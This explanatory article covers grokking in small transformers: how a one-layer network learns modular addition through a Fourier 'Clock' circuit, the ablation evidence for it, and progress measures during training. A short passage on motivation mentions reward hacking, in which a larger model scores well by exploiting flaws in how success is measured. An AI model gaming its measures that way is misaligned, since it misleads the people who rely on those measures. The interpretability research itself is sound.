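# Grokking and fully reverse-engineered algorithmic circuits in small transformers

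## Modular addition and the delayed generalization of small transformers

Grokking is a pattern of learning that researchers at OpenAI first reported in January 2022. A small neural network trained on a limited set of examples soon answers all of them correctly, but does no better than chance on examples outside the set. When training continues unchanged on the same examples, the network much later answers the unseen ones correctly too, in one case after about a thousand times as many steps as memorizing took. The puzzle is what could still have been improving during the delay, since the network already answered every training example correctly.

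Most of what researchers know about grokking comes from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They know the correct rule in advance, so they can inspect a trained network's internals to check whether it computes that rule or has only memorized its examples. They have worked out one such network's method in detail. It adds numbers by converting them into angles on a circle.

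### The task and the network

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number p. With p = 12, it works like a clock, so 11 + 2 = 1, an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). Mathematicians write the sum as a + b mod p, where a and b range from 0 to p − 1. All the possible sums fit in a table with p rows and p columns. For p = 113, the value in the best-known experiment, the table has 12,769 entries.

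An experimenter picks some entries at random as the training set and holds back the rest as the test set (some papers call it the validation set). Suppose p = 5 and the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of those three facts gives no answer for 2 + 4, whereas the rule gives 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses this example to point out that the lookup table and the rule do equally well on the training set, and that the test questions are the missing entries of the same addition table. A network's failure on the test set therefore can't be explained by the questions being of a different kind.

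The network is a transformer, the design also used in large language models. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a single-layer version, small enough to reverse-engineer. (Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it.) The network's input is three tokens (discrete symbols): a, b and an equals sign.

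The embedding turns each token into a vector, here a list of 128 numbers, by looking it up in a table of learned weights, and adds a second learned vector for the token's position. Attention then moves information between positions. Each of four attention heads forms a weighted average of the vectors in the row, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves, and adds a transformed copy of that average to the vector at the equals sign. Call the result x. It goes into a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, with 512 neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers and outputs it if it is positive and zero if it is not. The unembedding turns the neurons' outputs into 113 logits, one for each possible answer. A logit is the score an answer gets before a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's answer.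 In symbols,

logits(a, b) ≈ W_U · W_out · ReLU(W_in · x),

where W_in and W_out are the weights leading into and out of the neurons, W_U is the unembedding and ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers by zero. The equation is approximate because x also has a direct path round the MLP to the output. Nanda and colleagues removed that path and accuracy did not change.

These matrices contain a little over 200,000 weights in total. The main experiment trained on 30% of the table, about 3,800 sums, so the model had ample capacity to store each sum separately.

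Accuracy is the share of questions on which the highest logit belongs to the right answer. Training works by reducing loss, which is a finer measure. For a single question, loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so a network that spread its probability evenly over 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.7. Loss can fall a lot while accuracy stays the same. Zhao notes that the probability of the right answer could climb from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while accuracy stayed at zero, if some wrong answer remained slightly more probable each time.

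Nanda and colleagues point out that cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so grokking cannot be generalization that arrives after zero loss, as people often describe it. A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss, most easily by making all its logits larger, so there is always some pressure on its weights to change. This makes the delayed generalization a little less mysterious.

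At each training step, an algorithm called an optimizer nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the training loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion, which is 0.1% per step with the settings that Nanda and colleagues used. Weights that do nothing to lower the loss shrink towards zero, and among solutions that fit the training set equally well, training comes to favour those with small weights. Weight decay is a form of regularization, a family of techniques that push a network towards simpler solutions, usually to limit overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does poorly on new ones.

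### The 2022 experiments

OpenAI researchers discovered grokking by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to find out how many worked sums a language model needs before it can add any two numbers, and left some of their runs going for days instead of hours. Quanta Magazine reports that Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" to mean understanding something so completely that the observer merges with it.

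*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) frames the problem as filling in the blanks of a table, much like a Sudoku. Each table records an operation that takes two symbols and gives a third. The network receives each symbol as an arbitrary token, with no indication that 12 is written as a 1 followed by a 2 or that it lies between 11 and 13. It can learn about a token only from the equations in which that token appears.

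Some operations that look different to a person are therefore the same problem for the network. In multiplication mod 5, for example, each of the numbers 1 to 4 is a power of 2: 1 is 2⁰, 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2², and 3 is 2³, because 8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents mod 4, so 2 × 4 = 3 corresponds to 1 + 2 = 3. The multiplication table mod 5 is the addition table mod 4 with the symbols renamed. Likewise, for every prime p, the multiplication table for the nonzero numbers mod p is a renamed addition table mod p − 1. Division matches subtraction in the same way, and the two needed about the same amount of data in the experiments.

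All the experiments used a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings. The best-known run trained it on half of the possible equations for division mod 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1/2 is 49. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

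Power and colleagues deliberately made that run an extreme case. They gave most of their experiments 100,000 steps and strong weight decay, but they allowed this one up to a million steps without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. On another task, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the other techniques they tried. The extreme run also fits poorly with a later finding by Nanda and colleagues, whose networks did not grok modular addition without some form of regularization. This is one of several reasons why the cause of the delay is still in dispute.

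The length of the delay depends steeply on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this on a task in which the network predicts the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects in sequence. There are 120 such rearrangements, and the training set is a fraction of the table of all their pairs. When that fraction was between 25% and 30%, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. If that rate held over five points, the time would grow five to eight times. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and final validation accuracy stayed at 100% within a range of training-set sizes. This is unusual because in most machine learning, training on less data makes the final network worse. With larger training sets the delay shrank, and training and validation accuracy rose more nearly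 together.

The network failed to generalize on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y mod 97, it only memorized the training entries within the allotted steps, even when the training set held 95% of the table. It did generalize on an operation with no neat mathematical description, which divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. Operations where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar ones where it does, such as x − y. Power and colleagues suspected that this was partly because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

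Power and colleagues also plotted the output layer's weights in two dimensions. For modular addition, the numbers formed a ring that could be followed by repeatedly adding 8. Nobody had programmed the network to treat the symbols as numbers or to make them wrap around. They did not work out how the network used the ring.

### What counts as grokking

Most of the literature uses "grokking" to mean generalization to unseen examples that comes long after a network has fitted its training examples. Zhao makes this precise with an accuracy threshold close to 1, such as 99%. If t_train is the first step at which training accuracy reaches the threshold and t_test is the first step at which test accuracy does, a run groks when t_test is much larger than t_train, and the ratio t_test / t_train measures the delay. The ratio is about a thousand for the division run. In the modular addition runs of Nanda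 and colleagues, memorization was complete by about 1,400 passes through the training set and generalization came after about 10,000, a ratio of about seven. The definition sets no minimum ratio, so grokking is a matter of degree, and raising the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the ratio for the same run.

Nanda and colleagues add the condition that training loss and test loss must first diverge, with training loss falling while test loss rises, before they come together again. This excludes runs in which both improve together, however late or abruptly, including some that Power and colleagues would have counted.

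Whether a run groks depends on the training set and the settings as well as on the rule to be learned, so two papers can disagree about the same task and both be right. In sparse parity, the network must determine whether the number of −1s among a few hidden positions in a long row of 1s and −1s is odd or even. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that a network reached over 95% test accuracy on this task at the same time as it fitted the training set, and so did not grok, whereas all 20 of the paper's runs on modular multiplication did. However, *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes sparse parity among its standard examples of grokking.

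Grokking is also closely related to double descent, in which a network's error on unseen data falls, rises, and then falls again as the network grows or trains for longer. The textbook expectation is only the first fall and then a rise as overfitting sets in. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep Double Descent* that the second fall can occur on many image and translation tasks, both across networks of increasing size and during the training of one large network. The peak between the two falls is near the point where the training procedure can only just reduce training error to about zero. It is most pronounced when some of the training labels are wrong; in one experiment, they gave a fifth of the training images random false labels.

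Double descent and grokking differ in when test performance is poor and how poor it gets. In double descent, the network already classifies unseen images better than chance before test error rises to a peak, which comes around the time the network finishes fitting the training set. In grokking, test accuracy is near chance at that point and stays there long afterwards.

The contrast between grokking and double descent is much less clear in the loss. In the division run of Power and colleagues, validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell, which they described as a double descent. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that the two are one phenomenon. In their model, a network learns different patterns at different speeds. It first learns quick heuristics that generalize well, then memorizes, which generalizes badly,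 and finally learns a slow pattern that generalizes well and that training ultimately favors. The result is double descent if the heuristics are good, and grokking if they are nearly useless, because test accuracy then has no early peak to fall from.

They offer two pieces of evidence. When they repeated the division experiment, they found a small early bump in test accuracy, which they traced to a heuristic the network learns almost at once, that zero divided by anything is zero. Accuracy on the remaining questions then fell below chance, because each answer occurs only once in the table for a given nonzero x, so a network that associates x with the answers in its training set will favour answers that cannot be right on the unseen questions. They also trained networks of many sizes on the same task. After enough steps, test loss fell, rose and fell again as size increased, and only networks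 well beyond the size needed to fit the training set achieved good accuracy on unseen questions. They call this model-wise grokking.

Producing both curves by changing a few numbers in one model does not prove that they share a mechanism. Chou and colleagues examined the final layer, which reads off the answer, separately from the rest of the network. On the arithmetic tasks, the earlier layers improved slowly and steadily throughout the apparent standstill. In a case of double descent over training time, the earlier layers got worse for a while and the final layer did not match them, which Chou and colleagues attributed to an unusual training recipe. This is only one example, but it is evidence against a shared mechanism. Whether or not the mechanism is shared, grokking can still be described as generalization delayed past the point where the network fits its training data.

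Similar language also describes a third phenomenon, the appearance of new abilities as language models get bigger. Each point on the graph is a separate model, and the models differ in size or amount of training. They need not have memorized anything first. Some of these jumps come from how the ability is scored. As Zhao shows, the reported score will jump if a benchmark records only whether a smoothly rising quantity has passed a threshold. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless treated grokking as a small case that takes little compute and can be used to study this wider kind of abrupt change.

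### Taking data away

Networks can also learn suddenly without memorizing, and an experiment in the appendix to the paper by Nanda and colleagues separates this suddenness from delayed generalization. They trained a small transformer on each of three tasks, first with a practically endless supply of new examples and then again on a small fixed set.

The first task was ordinary addition of five-digit numbers. There are ten billion pairs of such numbers, so with fresh pairs at every step, the training data almost never repeated and memorizing it would not have helped. Training loss and test loss followed the same curve, which fell in several abrupt drops as the network learned to produce one digit of the answer after another. With only 700 training pairs, the network showed grokking. Training loss fell while test loss stayed high, and test loss fell sharply only later.

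In the second task, the network received a random string of tokens with one stretch repeated and had to predict the repetition. Given 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3, it should continue with 1 9. With endless data, the network improved sharply once, when it formed a circuit (a part that carries out one identifiable computation) for finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. The third task, the skip trigram, was even simpler. The network had to output the only token in the string that was 10 or higher. On both tasks, the networks improved suddenly but without delay when they had endless data, and the same networks grokked when they had only 512 examples.

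Nanda and colleagues conclude for the second and third tasks that restricting the data is both necessary and sufficient for grokking. They kept weight decay on throughout and report a single small training set for each task, so "sufficient" needs some qualification. Their results on modular addition show that a training set can be too small for grokking as well as too large. With p = 113, networks grokked when trained on 30–50% of the table. At 60% or more they generalized straight away, and at 10% or 20% they had not generalized after 40,000 passes through the data.

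The number of training examples alone does not determine whether a network generalizes, either. With p = 401, a training set of 5% of the table contains about 8,000 sums, twice as many as in the main experiment, but the networks only memorized them. At 20% they generalized immediately. Nanda and colleagues tried only one share in between, 10%, and the networks again only memorized. If such a network does grok at p = 401, it does so at a share they did not test.

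The three tasks show that the abruptness and the lateness of grokking have separate causes. A network can acquire a skill abruptly without memorizing first. When data are limited, however, it memorizes the training examples first, and a gap opens between the training and test curves. An explanation of grokking therefore has to cover both why the general solution appears so suddenly and why it does not appear sooner.

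### Two questions

Delayed generalization raises practical concerns beyond modular addition. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, AI researcher Hattie Zhou asked, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?" Nanda and colleagues open their paper with a related concern, citing earlier work in which making a model as little as 30% larger could cause reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. Davies and colleagues suggest that developers may need to be certain a model is safe before scaling it beyond their control, and that this may require a theory of how networks generalize.

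Findings from modular addition may not extend to more realistic settings. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the data grow, and that attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings had so far failed. Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything else networks do.

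The first question is what researchers know about how these small networks compute sums, how well the evidence supports that account, and what happens during the long delay before the networks generalize. The second is how useful that knowledge is for judging whether a language model with a million times as many weights is safe.

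## The Fourier addition circuit and the evidence for it

The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered adds numbers much as one adds hours on a clock. It represents each number as an angle, adds the two input angles and favours the answer whose angle matches the total. Nanda and colleagues called this method Fourier multiplication, while Zhong, Liu and colleagues called it the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The Fourier addition circuit is the circuit that carries out this method in a trained network.

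### The Clock algorithm

On a clock face, the hours are 30° apart, and 10 + 3 = 1 because 300° plus 90° is 390°, which points the same way as 30°. Addition mod p works the same way, with the numbers 0 to p − 1 spaced 360/p degrees apart.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Its embedding converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). The constant w is 2πk/p, where the frequency k is the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. With k = 1, they go round once in their usual order. With k = 14 and p = 113, adding 1 turns the point by 44.6°, so adding 8 turns it almost all the way round, and numbers that differ by 8 end up side by side.

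The network needs the values of its sines and cosines at only 113 points. As Nanda explained on the podcast AXRP, a lookup table such as the embedding can store these as easily as any other 113 values. The sine and cosine also explain the ring that the OpenAI researchers saw when they plotted their network's weights. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first write-up of this work, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) point out that plotting the cosine against the sine at one frequency gives a circle. Neighbours on such a circle differ by a fixed amount, which was 8 in the OpenAI plot.

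The next step combines the two points into one, using the angle-sum identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

(The 2023 paper misprints the first of these when describing the algorithm but gives it correctly later.) This is the difficult step for a network because multiplying a function of a by a function of b takes a nonlinear operation, whereas adding and subtracting take only a matrix of weights. The attention heads and the MLP perform this multiplication together.

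The output layer then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can keep in its weights, so this is again a weighted sum. Geometrically, the sum turns the combined point back by the angle wc and measures how close the result is to the zero position. If c is the right answer, the two rotations cancel and the score is 1, the largest value a cosine can take. The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds the scores.

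Zhao explains why waves suit this task. Adding a fixed number to every input rotates the circle for each frequency by a fixed angle and never mixes frequencies. The addition table, which looks like thousands of unrelated facts, therefore splits into separate rotations that a network can handle independently.

### An example with seven numbers

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The ordinary sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

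At frequency 1, each step is 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3°, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 6 is at 308.6°, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The identities give the combined point a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78), or about −0.22, and a sine of about 0.97. This point is at 102.9°, exactly two steps round the circle, so the candidate 2 scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 are each one step away and score 0.62.

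Frequencies 2 and 3 put the same seven numbers in a different order round the circle, so different wrong answers come close to the right one:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
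| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer has the highest score at every frequency, so a single frequency would be enough to rank it first. But training lowers the loss, which depends on how far ahead the right answer is. If these scores were the logits, the softmax would give the right answer a probability of 31% with frequency 1 alone and 85% with all three. The larger total score explains only part of this increase. Tripling the strength of frequency 1 alone would raise the probability to 59%, because the scores of the two neighbours would grow too. With three frequencies, each wrong answer's good score at one frequency cancels against its bad scores at the others.

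The need for several frequencies is much greater at p = 113. At every frequency, some wrong answer lies only 3.2° from the right one and scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues work through the frequencies their network used. At frequency 14, this wrong answer is the number 8 places from the right one, but the same number scores −0.99 at frequency 35. The number 16 places away scores 0.99 and 0.96 at these two frequencies, but about −0.65 at frequency 52. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

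Enlarging all the logits would widen a narrow lead. But the trained network's loss corresponds to a lead of about 15, and reaching that from 0.0015 would require multiplying the single wave by roughly 10,000. Weight decay heavily penalizes weights that large.

With p = 7, the three frequencies in the table are the only distinct ones, since frequency 4 gives the same cosines as frequency 3, 5 the same as 2, and 6 the same as 1. When a network uses every frequency with equal weight, the cancellation is perfect, and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5 however large p is. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in a simpler network trained with p = 23, whose 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the transformer used only five. Nanda and Lieberum could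 not explain why it used that number, or those particular frequencies.

### Looking for it in a trained network

The main evidence comes from the single-layer network with 512 MLP neurons and p = 113, trained on 30% of all pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, using the whole set at every step. They used AdamW, an optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the loss gradient, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. By the end, the network answered every pair correctly.

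Nanda did not have the algorithm in mind when he began, and did nothing to steer the network towards it. He said on AXRP that it took him a week and a half of staring at the weights to see what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine his explanation.

His main tool was the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers, without losing information, as a constant plus 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves, one pair for each frequency. Since this works for any list, it is evidence of structure in the network's weights only if they need few of these waves. Random numbers would need nearly all of them.

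### Periodic weights

Only six of the 56 frequencies have appreciable size in the embedding: 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All but 31 reappear later in the network, and Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies.

The same waves appear in every later stage of the model. How strongly an attention head attends to a rather than b varies periodically at a single frequency, which is 35 for one head, 52 for another and 42 for the remaining two. A short formula with one frequency per head explains 98–99% of the variance in these attention patterns. (The variance explained is the share of a quantity's variation that a formula reproduces.) The MLP neurons are also periodic. The logits depend on both inputs, so they are described using 12,769 products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Only 20 of these have appreciable size, and they are the four products of sines and cosines in the angle-sum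 identities at each of the five key frequencies.

Memorizing the training sums would not require this much order, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But more than one method is compatible with such order. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which looks for the same identities in an image-generating network, argues that periodicity somewhere in a network is not enough to show an algorithmic solution, which should combine a factor from a with a factor from b into products that represent a + b. For example, some of the networks studied by Zhong and colleagues also place the numbers on circles but then use what they call the Pizza algorithm, which averages two points on a circle and reads off the direction of the midpoint.

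Frequency 31 illustrates another weakness, because it is clearly present in the embedding but the rest of the network makes no significant use of it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this kind of inference to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Good enough instruments might make this possible, but that would not mean the pond represents the word. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

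A network may be using an algorithm even when no pattern is visible, because a few clean waves under one labelling of the numbers can look like noise under another. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers who trained transformers on modular multiplication reported that the networks used all frequencies, with no clear sparse structure. The paper relabels each number by its exponent, which turns a multiplication table into an addition table, and describes the network's method as a Clock on those exponents.

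### What the output layer reads

A stricter test starts from the output end. Between the 512 neurons and the 113 logits lies a single matrix, W_L, the product of the unembedding and the MLP's output weights. Each logit could in principle weigh the neurons in its own way. Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix has approximately rank 10, which means that the output layer condenses the 512 activations into ten weighted sums and builds all 113 logits from those. The ten correspond to the cosine and the sine of each key frequency:

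W_L ≈ Σ_k [cos(w_k c) u_kᵀ + sin(w_k c) v_kᵀ]

Here w_k is 2πk/113, c runs over the candidate answers, and u_k and v_k are the lists of neuron weights for the two sums at frequency k. The part of the matrix this formula misses is under 0.55% of the size of the whole.

If the network uses the Clock algorithm, then among those ten sums, each one with weights u_k should be a multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)), and each one with weights v_k should be a multiple of sin(w_k(a + b)). For frequency 14, the sum with weights u_k was mostly 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires these two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are, though they could have taken any values. In each of the ten sums, a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

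A sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) terms with five adjustable weights, one for each key frequency, also explains 95% of the variance in the model's roughly 1.4 million logits (113 for each of 12,769 pairs). When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the values from this formula, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

This is the most specific evidence, because it tests quantities that the algorithm predicts. But a mistaken account of the algorithm can still produce a fit that would count as good in many fields. Zhong and colleagues showed this by fitting the Clock formula to a network that uses the Pizza algorithm. With the network reduced to one circle at a time, the Clock formula still explained about 75% of the variance in its logits, compared with 99% for the correct formula. The 95% for the main network is well above 75%, as are the figures for the ten sums. The fit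 doesn't explain how the MLP came to contain these waves.

### Neurons with a single frequency

Nanda and colleagues tried to describe each MLP neuron with a formula that uses a single key frequency, w. The formula has nine terms: a constant, the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and the four products of a wa term and a wb term. It explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%).

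They then sorted the 433 neurons by frequency and traced each group's output. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group affect the logits only through the cosine and sine waves of frequency 14, and the other groups likewise act only through waves of their own frequency. The network thus consists largely of five parallel addition circuits, each with its own frequency and neurons, whose outputs are combined only in the logits.

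The angle-sum identities use the four products in the formula, so the formula connects the waves in the embedding to those in the output. But the formulas describe the neurons' outputs and reveal little about how the weights produce them. They also leave out 79 neurons, a count that depends on the chosen 85% threshold. Some of the remaining neurons have a pattern of their own. Nanda and Lieberum mention a sixth group that belongs to no frequency and whose purpose they did not know.

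Single-frequency neurons don't show that a network uses the Clock algorithm either. In the network He et al. studied, each neuron they examined had input and output weights that almost perfectly followed cosine curves of a single frequency. That network has no attention layer and passes the sum of the two input vectors to the neurons, which is close to the design in which Zhong et al. found the Pizza algorithm.

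### Ablations

All the evidence so far comes from observing the network as it runs. An ablation removes or replaces part of the network to see what depends on it. Nanda and colleagues ran several ablations, and the table lists the loss after each. For comparison, assigning equal probability to every possible answer gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
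| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the neurons' activations | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten sums that the output layer reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten sums and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. They later turned these ablations into measures of progress during training: restricted loss, computed with only the key frequencies, and excluded loss, computed without them.

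Deleting everything outside the key frequencies removes most of the network's output but slightly improves its performance. The original loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means that the network typically gives the right answer a probability of 0.99999976, and the ablation raises this to 0.99999993. The improvement rules out the network depending on a second method outside the key frequencies, because deleting that method should have made performance worse.

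The last row of the table rules out the reverse possibility, that the ten sums are a by-product and something else produces the answers. Without the sums, the network does worse than if it assigned every answer equal probability. Another strength of this test is that it removes directions (weighted combinations of neurons) and leaves each neuron's other contributions alone. Millière and Buckner explain that switching off whole neurons damages more than the function under study, because networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons and a single neuron often takes part in several functions.

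The logit ablations are more open to question. To split the logits into frequencies, Nanda and colleagues ran all 12,769 pairs through the network and then transformed the complete table of results. The amount they subtracted from one pair's logits therefore depended on the logits for all the others, so the same operation could not be carried out on a network processing a single pair. Nanda raised this himself on AXRP, calling the procedure "reasonable to take issue with." The ablation of the ten sums avoids the problem because it can be done on one pair at a time.

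Ablations are also better evidence of which parts matter than of what those parts do. Removing a key frequency should also hurt a network that runs the Pizza algorithm, since its logits contain the same waves. The case for the Clock depends on both the fits and the ablations. The fits show that the quantities inside the network have the form the algorithm predicts, and the ablations show that the network's answers depend on those quantities and almost nothing else.

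### Other seeds, primes and depths

To check that the result was not specific to one network, Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more, trained with the same settings but different random seeds, which set the initial weights. All four grokked, and each used only three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. At those frequencies, waves in a + b explained 92.7–99.3% of the variance in the sums that the output layer reads. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it by about 70%, as in the main run. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), which examines how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, also found that the key frequencies differ between training runs. The algorithm stays the same across runs, but the choice of frequencies appears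 to depend on the random initial weights.

Next they changed the settings. For each group of runs, the table gives the number of key frequencies and the share of the logit variance that the Clock formula explains.

| Networks | Runs | Key frequencies | Variance in logits explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1 | 5 | 95% |
| Training set of 40–90% of the table | 6 | 2–5 | 64–99% |
| p = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 89–98% |
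| p = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95–99% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84–92% |
| Dropout of 0.5 instead of weight decay | 3 | 5–7 | 86–89% |
| Dropout of 0.2 instead of weight decay | 3 | 8–9 | 71–74% |

Nanda and colleagues conclude from this that every network trained with weight decay that generalizes correctly uses "some variation" of the algorithm. The evidence is strong for one-layer networks at nearby settings. The results for p = 109 are as clean as those for p = 113, and the results for p = 53 are nearly as clean, although these networks needed five times as much weight decay to generalize at all. The two-layer networks fit the algorithm less closely.

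The formula fits a few of the runs poorly. The network trained on 80% of the table used only two frequencies, 38 and 41, and the formula explained just 64% of the variance in its logits, though the network answered nearly every question correctly. In the runs with 40% and 50% of the table, the match between the sums fed to the output layer and the predicted waves averaged about 84%, but it varied so much that at least one sum must have matched badly. The paper doesn't explain these poor fits. It also reports no such measurements for p = 401, so any claim that the algorithm carries over to larger moduli depends on extrapolating the trend from smaller ones.

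Dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step, produced the least tidy networks. Their embeddings were not sparse in frequency, and at a dropout rate of 0.2 the fit was no better than what Zhong and colleagues got with the wrong formula. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training and that dropout makes networks compute the same things redundantly.

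Nanda and Lieberum also reported in 2022 that an MLP-only network learned the same algorithm. They inferred this from its weights, which were sparse in frequency, and its neurons, which were grouped by frequency. Zhong and colleagues later found the Pizza algorithm in a transformer whose attention was held constant, which makes it equivalent to an MLP. Sparse weights and single-frequency neurons are consistent with both algorithms, so the 2022 conclusion about the MLP is doubtful.

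The most recent check used the original network, whose weights are public. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, confirmed that the network answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, then tested whether it really multiplies. The angle-sum identities amount to multiplying two complex numbers, which are points in a plane. If one of these moves round a tiny circle while the other stays fixed, their product moves round a tiny circle too. To test for this, the researchers fed the network points that correspond to no actual number and measured the output at each key frequency.

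The tiny circles came out as ellipses, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as they were wide. In some regions the direction of travel was reversed, over about 1% of the points sampled at frequency 14 and 21% at frequency 42. Late in training, six runs showed similar distortion at most of their main frequencies. On 8,939 pairs that the network had not trained on, the amount of distortion was almost unrelated to the network's margin for the right answer. The network closely matches multiplication on the 113 inputs it can receive, the only points where training required a match, but departs from it as soon as the inputs move off those points.

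## Progress measures and the three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which circuit the trained network used, they could look for it at earlier points in training. They could not track its development with test accuracy, which stayed low for thousands of epochs, so they needed a progress measure. This is a quantity that changes smoothly before an abrupt change in performance and is causally tied to it.

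### Hidden progress on parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of progress measures in a study of sparse parity, a task where the right answer is the product of the numbers at k unknown positions in a row of 1s and −1s. With 50 numbers in the row and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible choices of positions. A network that multiplies only two of the three right numbers is correct half the time, which is no better than guessing.

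Most of the networks went through a long plateau, in which neither the loss nor the error rate seemed to improve, and then improved rapidly. The networks received new random examples at every step, so memorization cannot explain the plateau.

Training does not appear to be a random search for the right weights. If it were, some runs would finish almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The starting weights also largely determined how long a run took, even when the training examples changed.

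Barak and colleagues concluded that the gradient favours the right numbers slightly from the start and that training keeps amplifying this advantage. They worked this out exactly for an idealized network whose output is a product of k weighted sums, each containing one of the right numbers. With infinitely small training steps, the weight on each right number grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 such weights, and the weights on the wrong numbers do not move. If k = 3 and every weight starts at 1, each right weight follows

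w(t) = 1/(1 − t),

where t is the fraction of the total training time that has passed. Halfway through, the right weights have only doubled. They reach 10 at 90% of the time and 100 at 99%. The growth never pauses, but the answers barely improve until the right weights outweigh the many wrong ones in their sums. For k of 3 or more and long inputs, Barak and colleagues prove that such a network spends almost all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49%.

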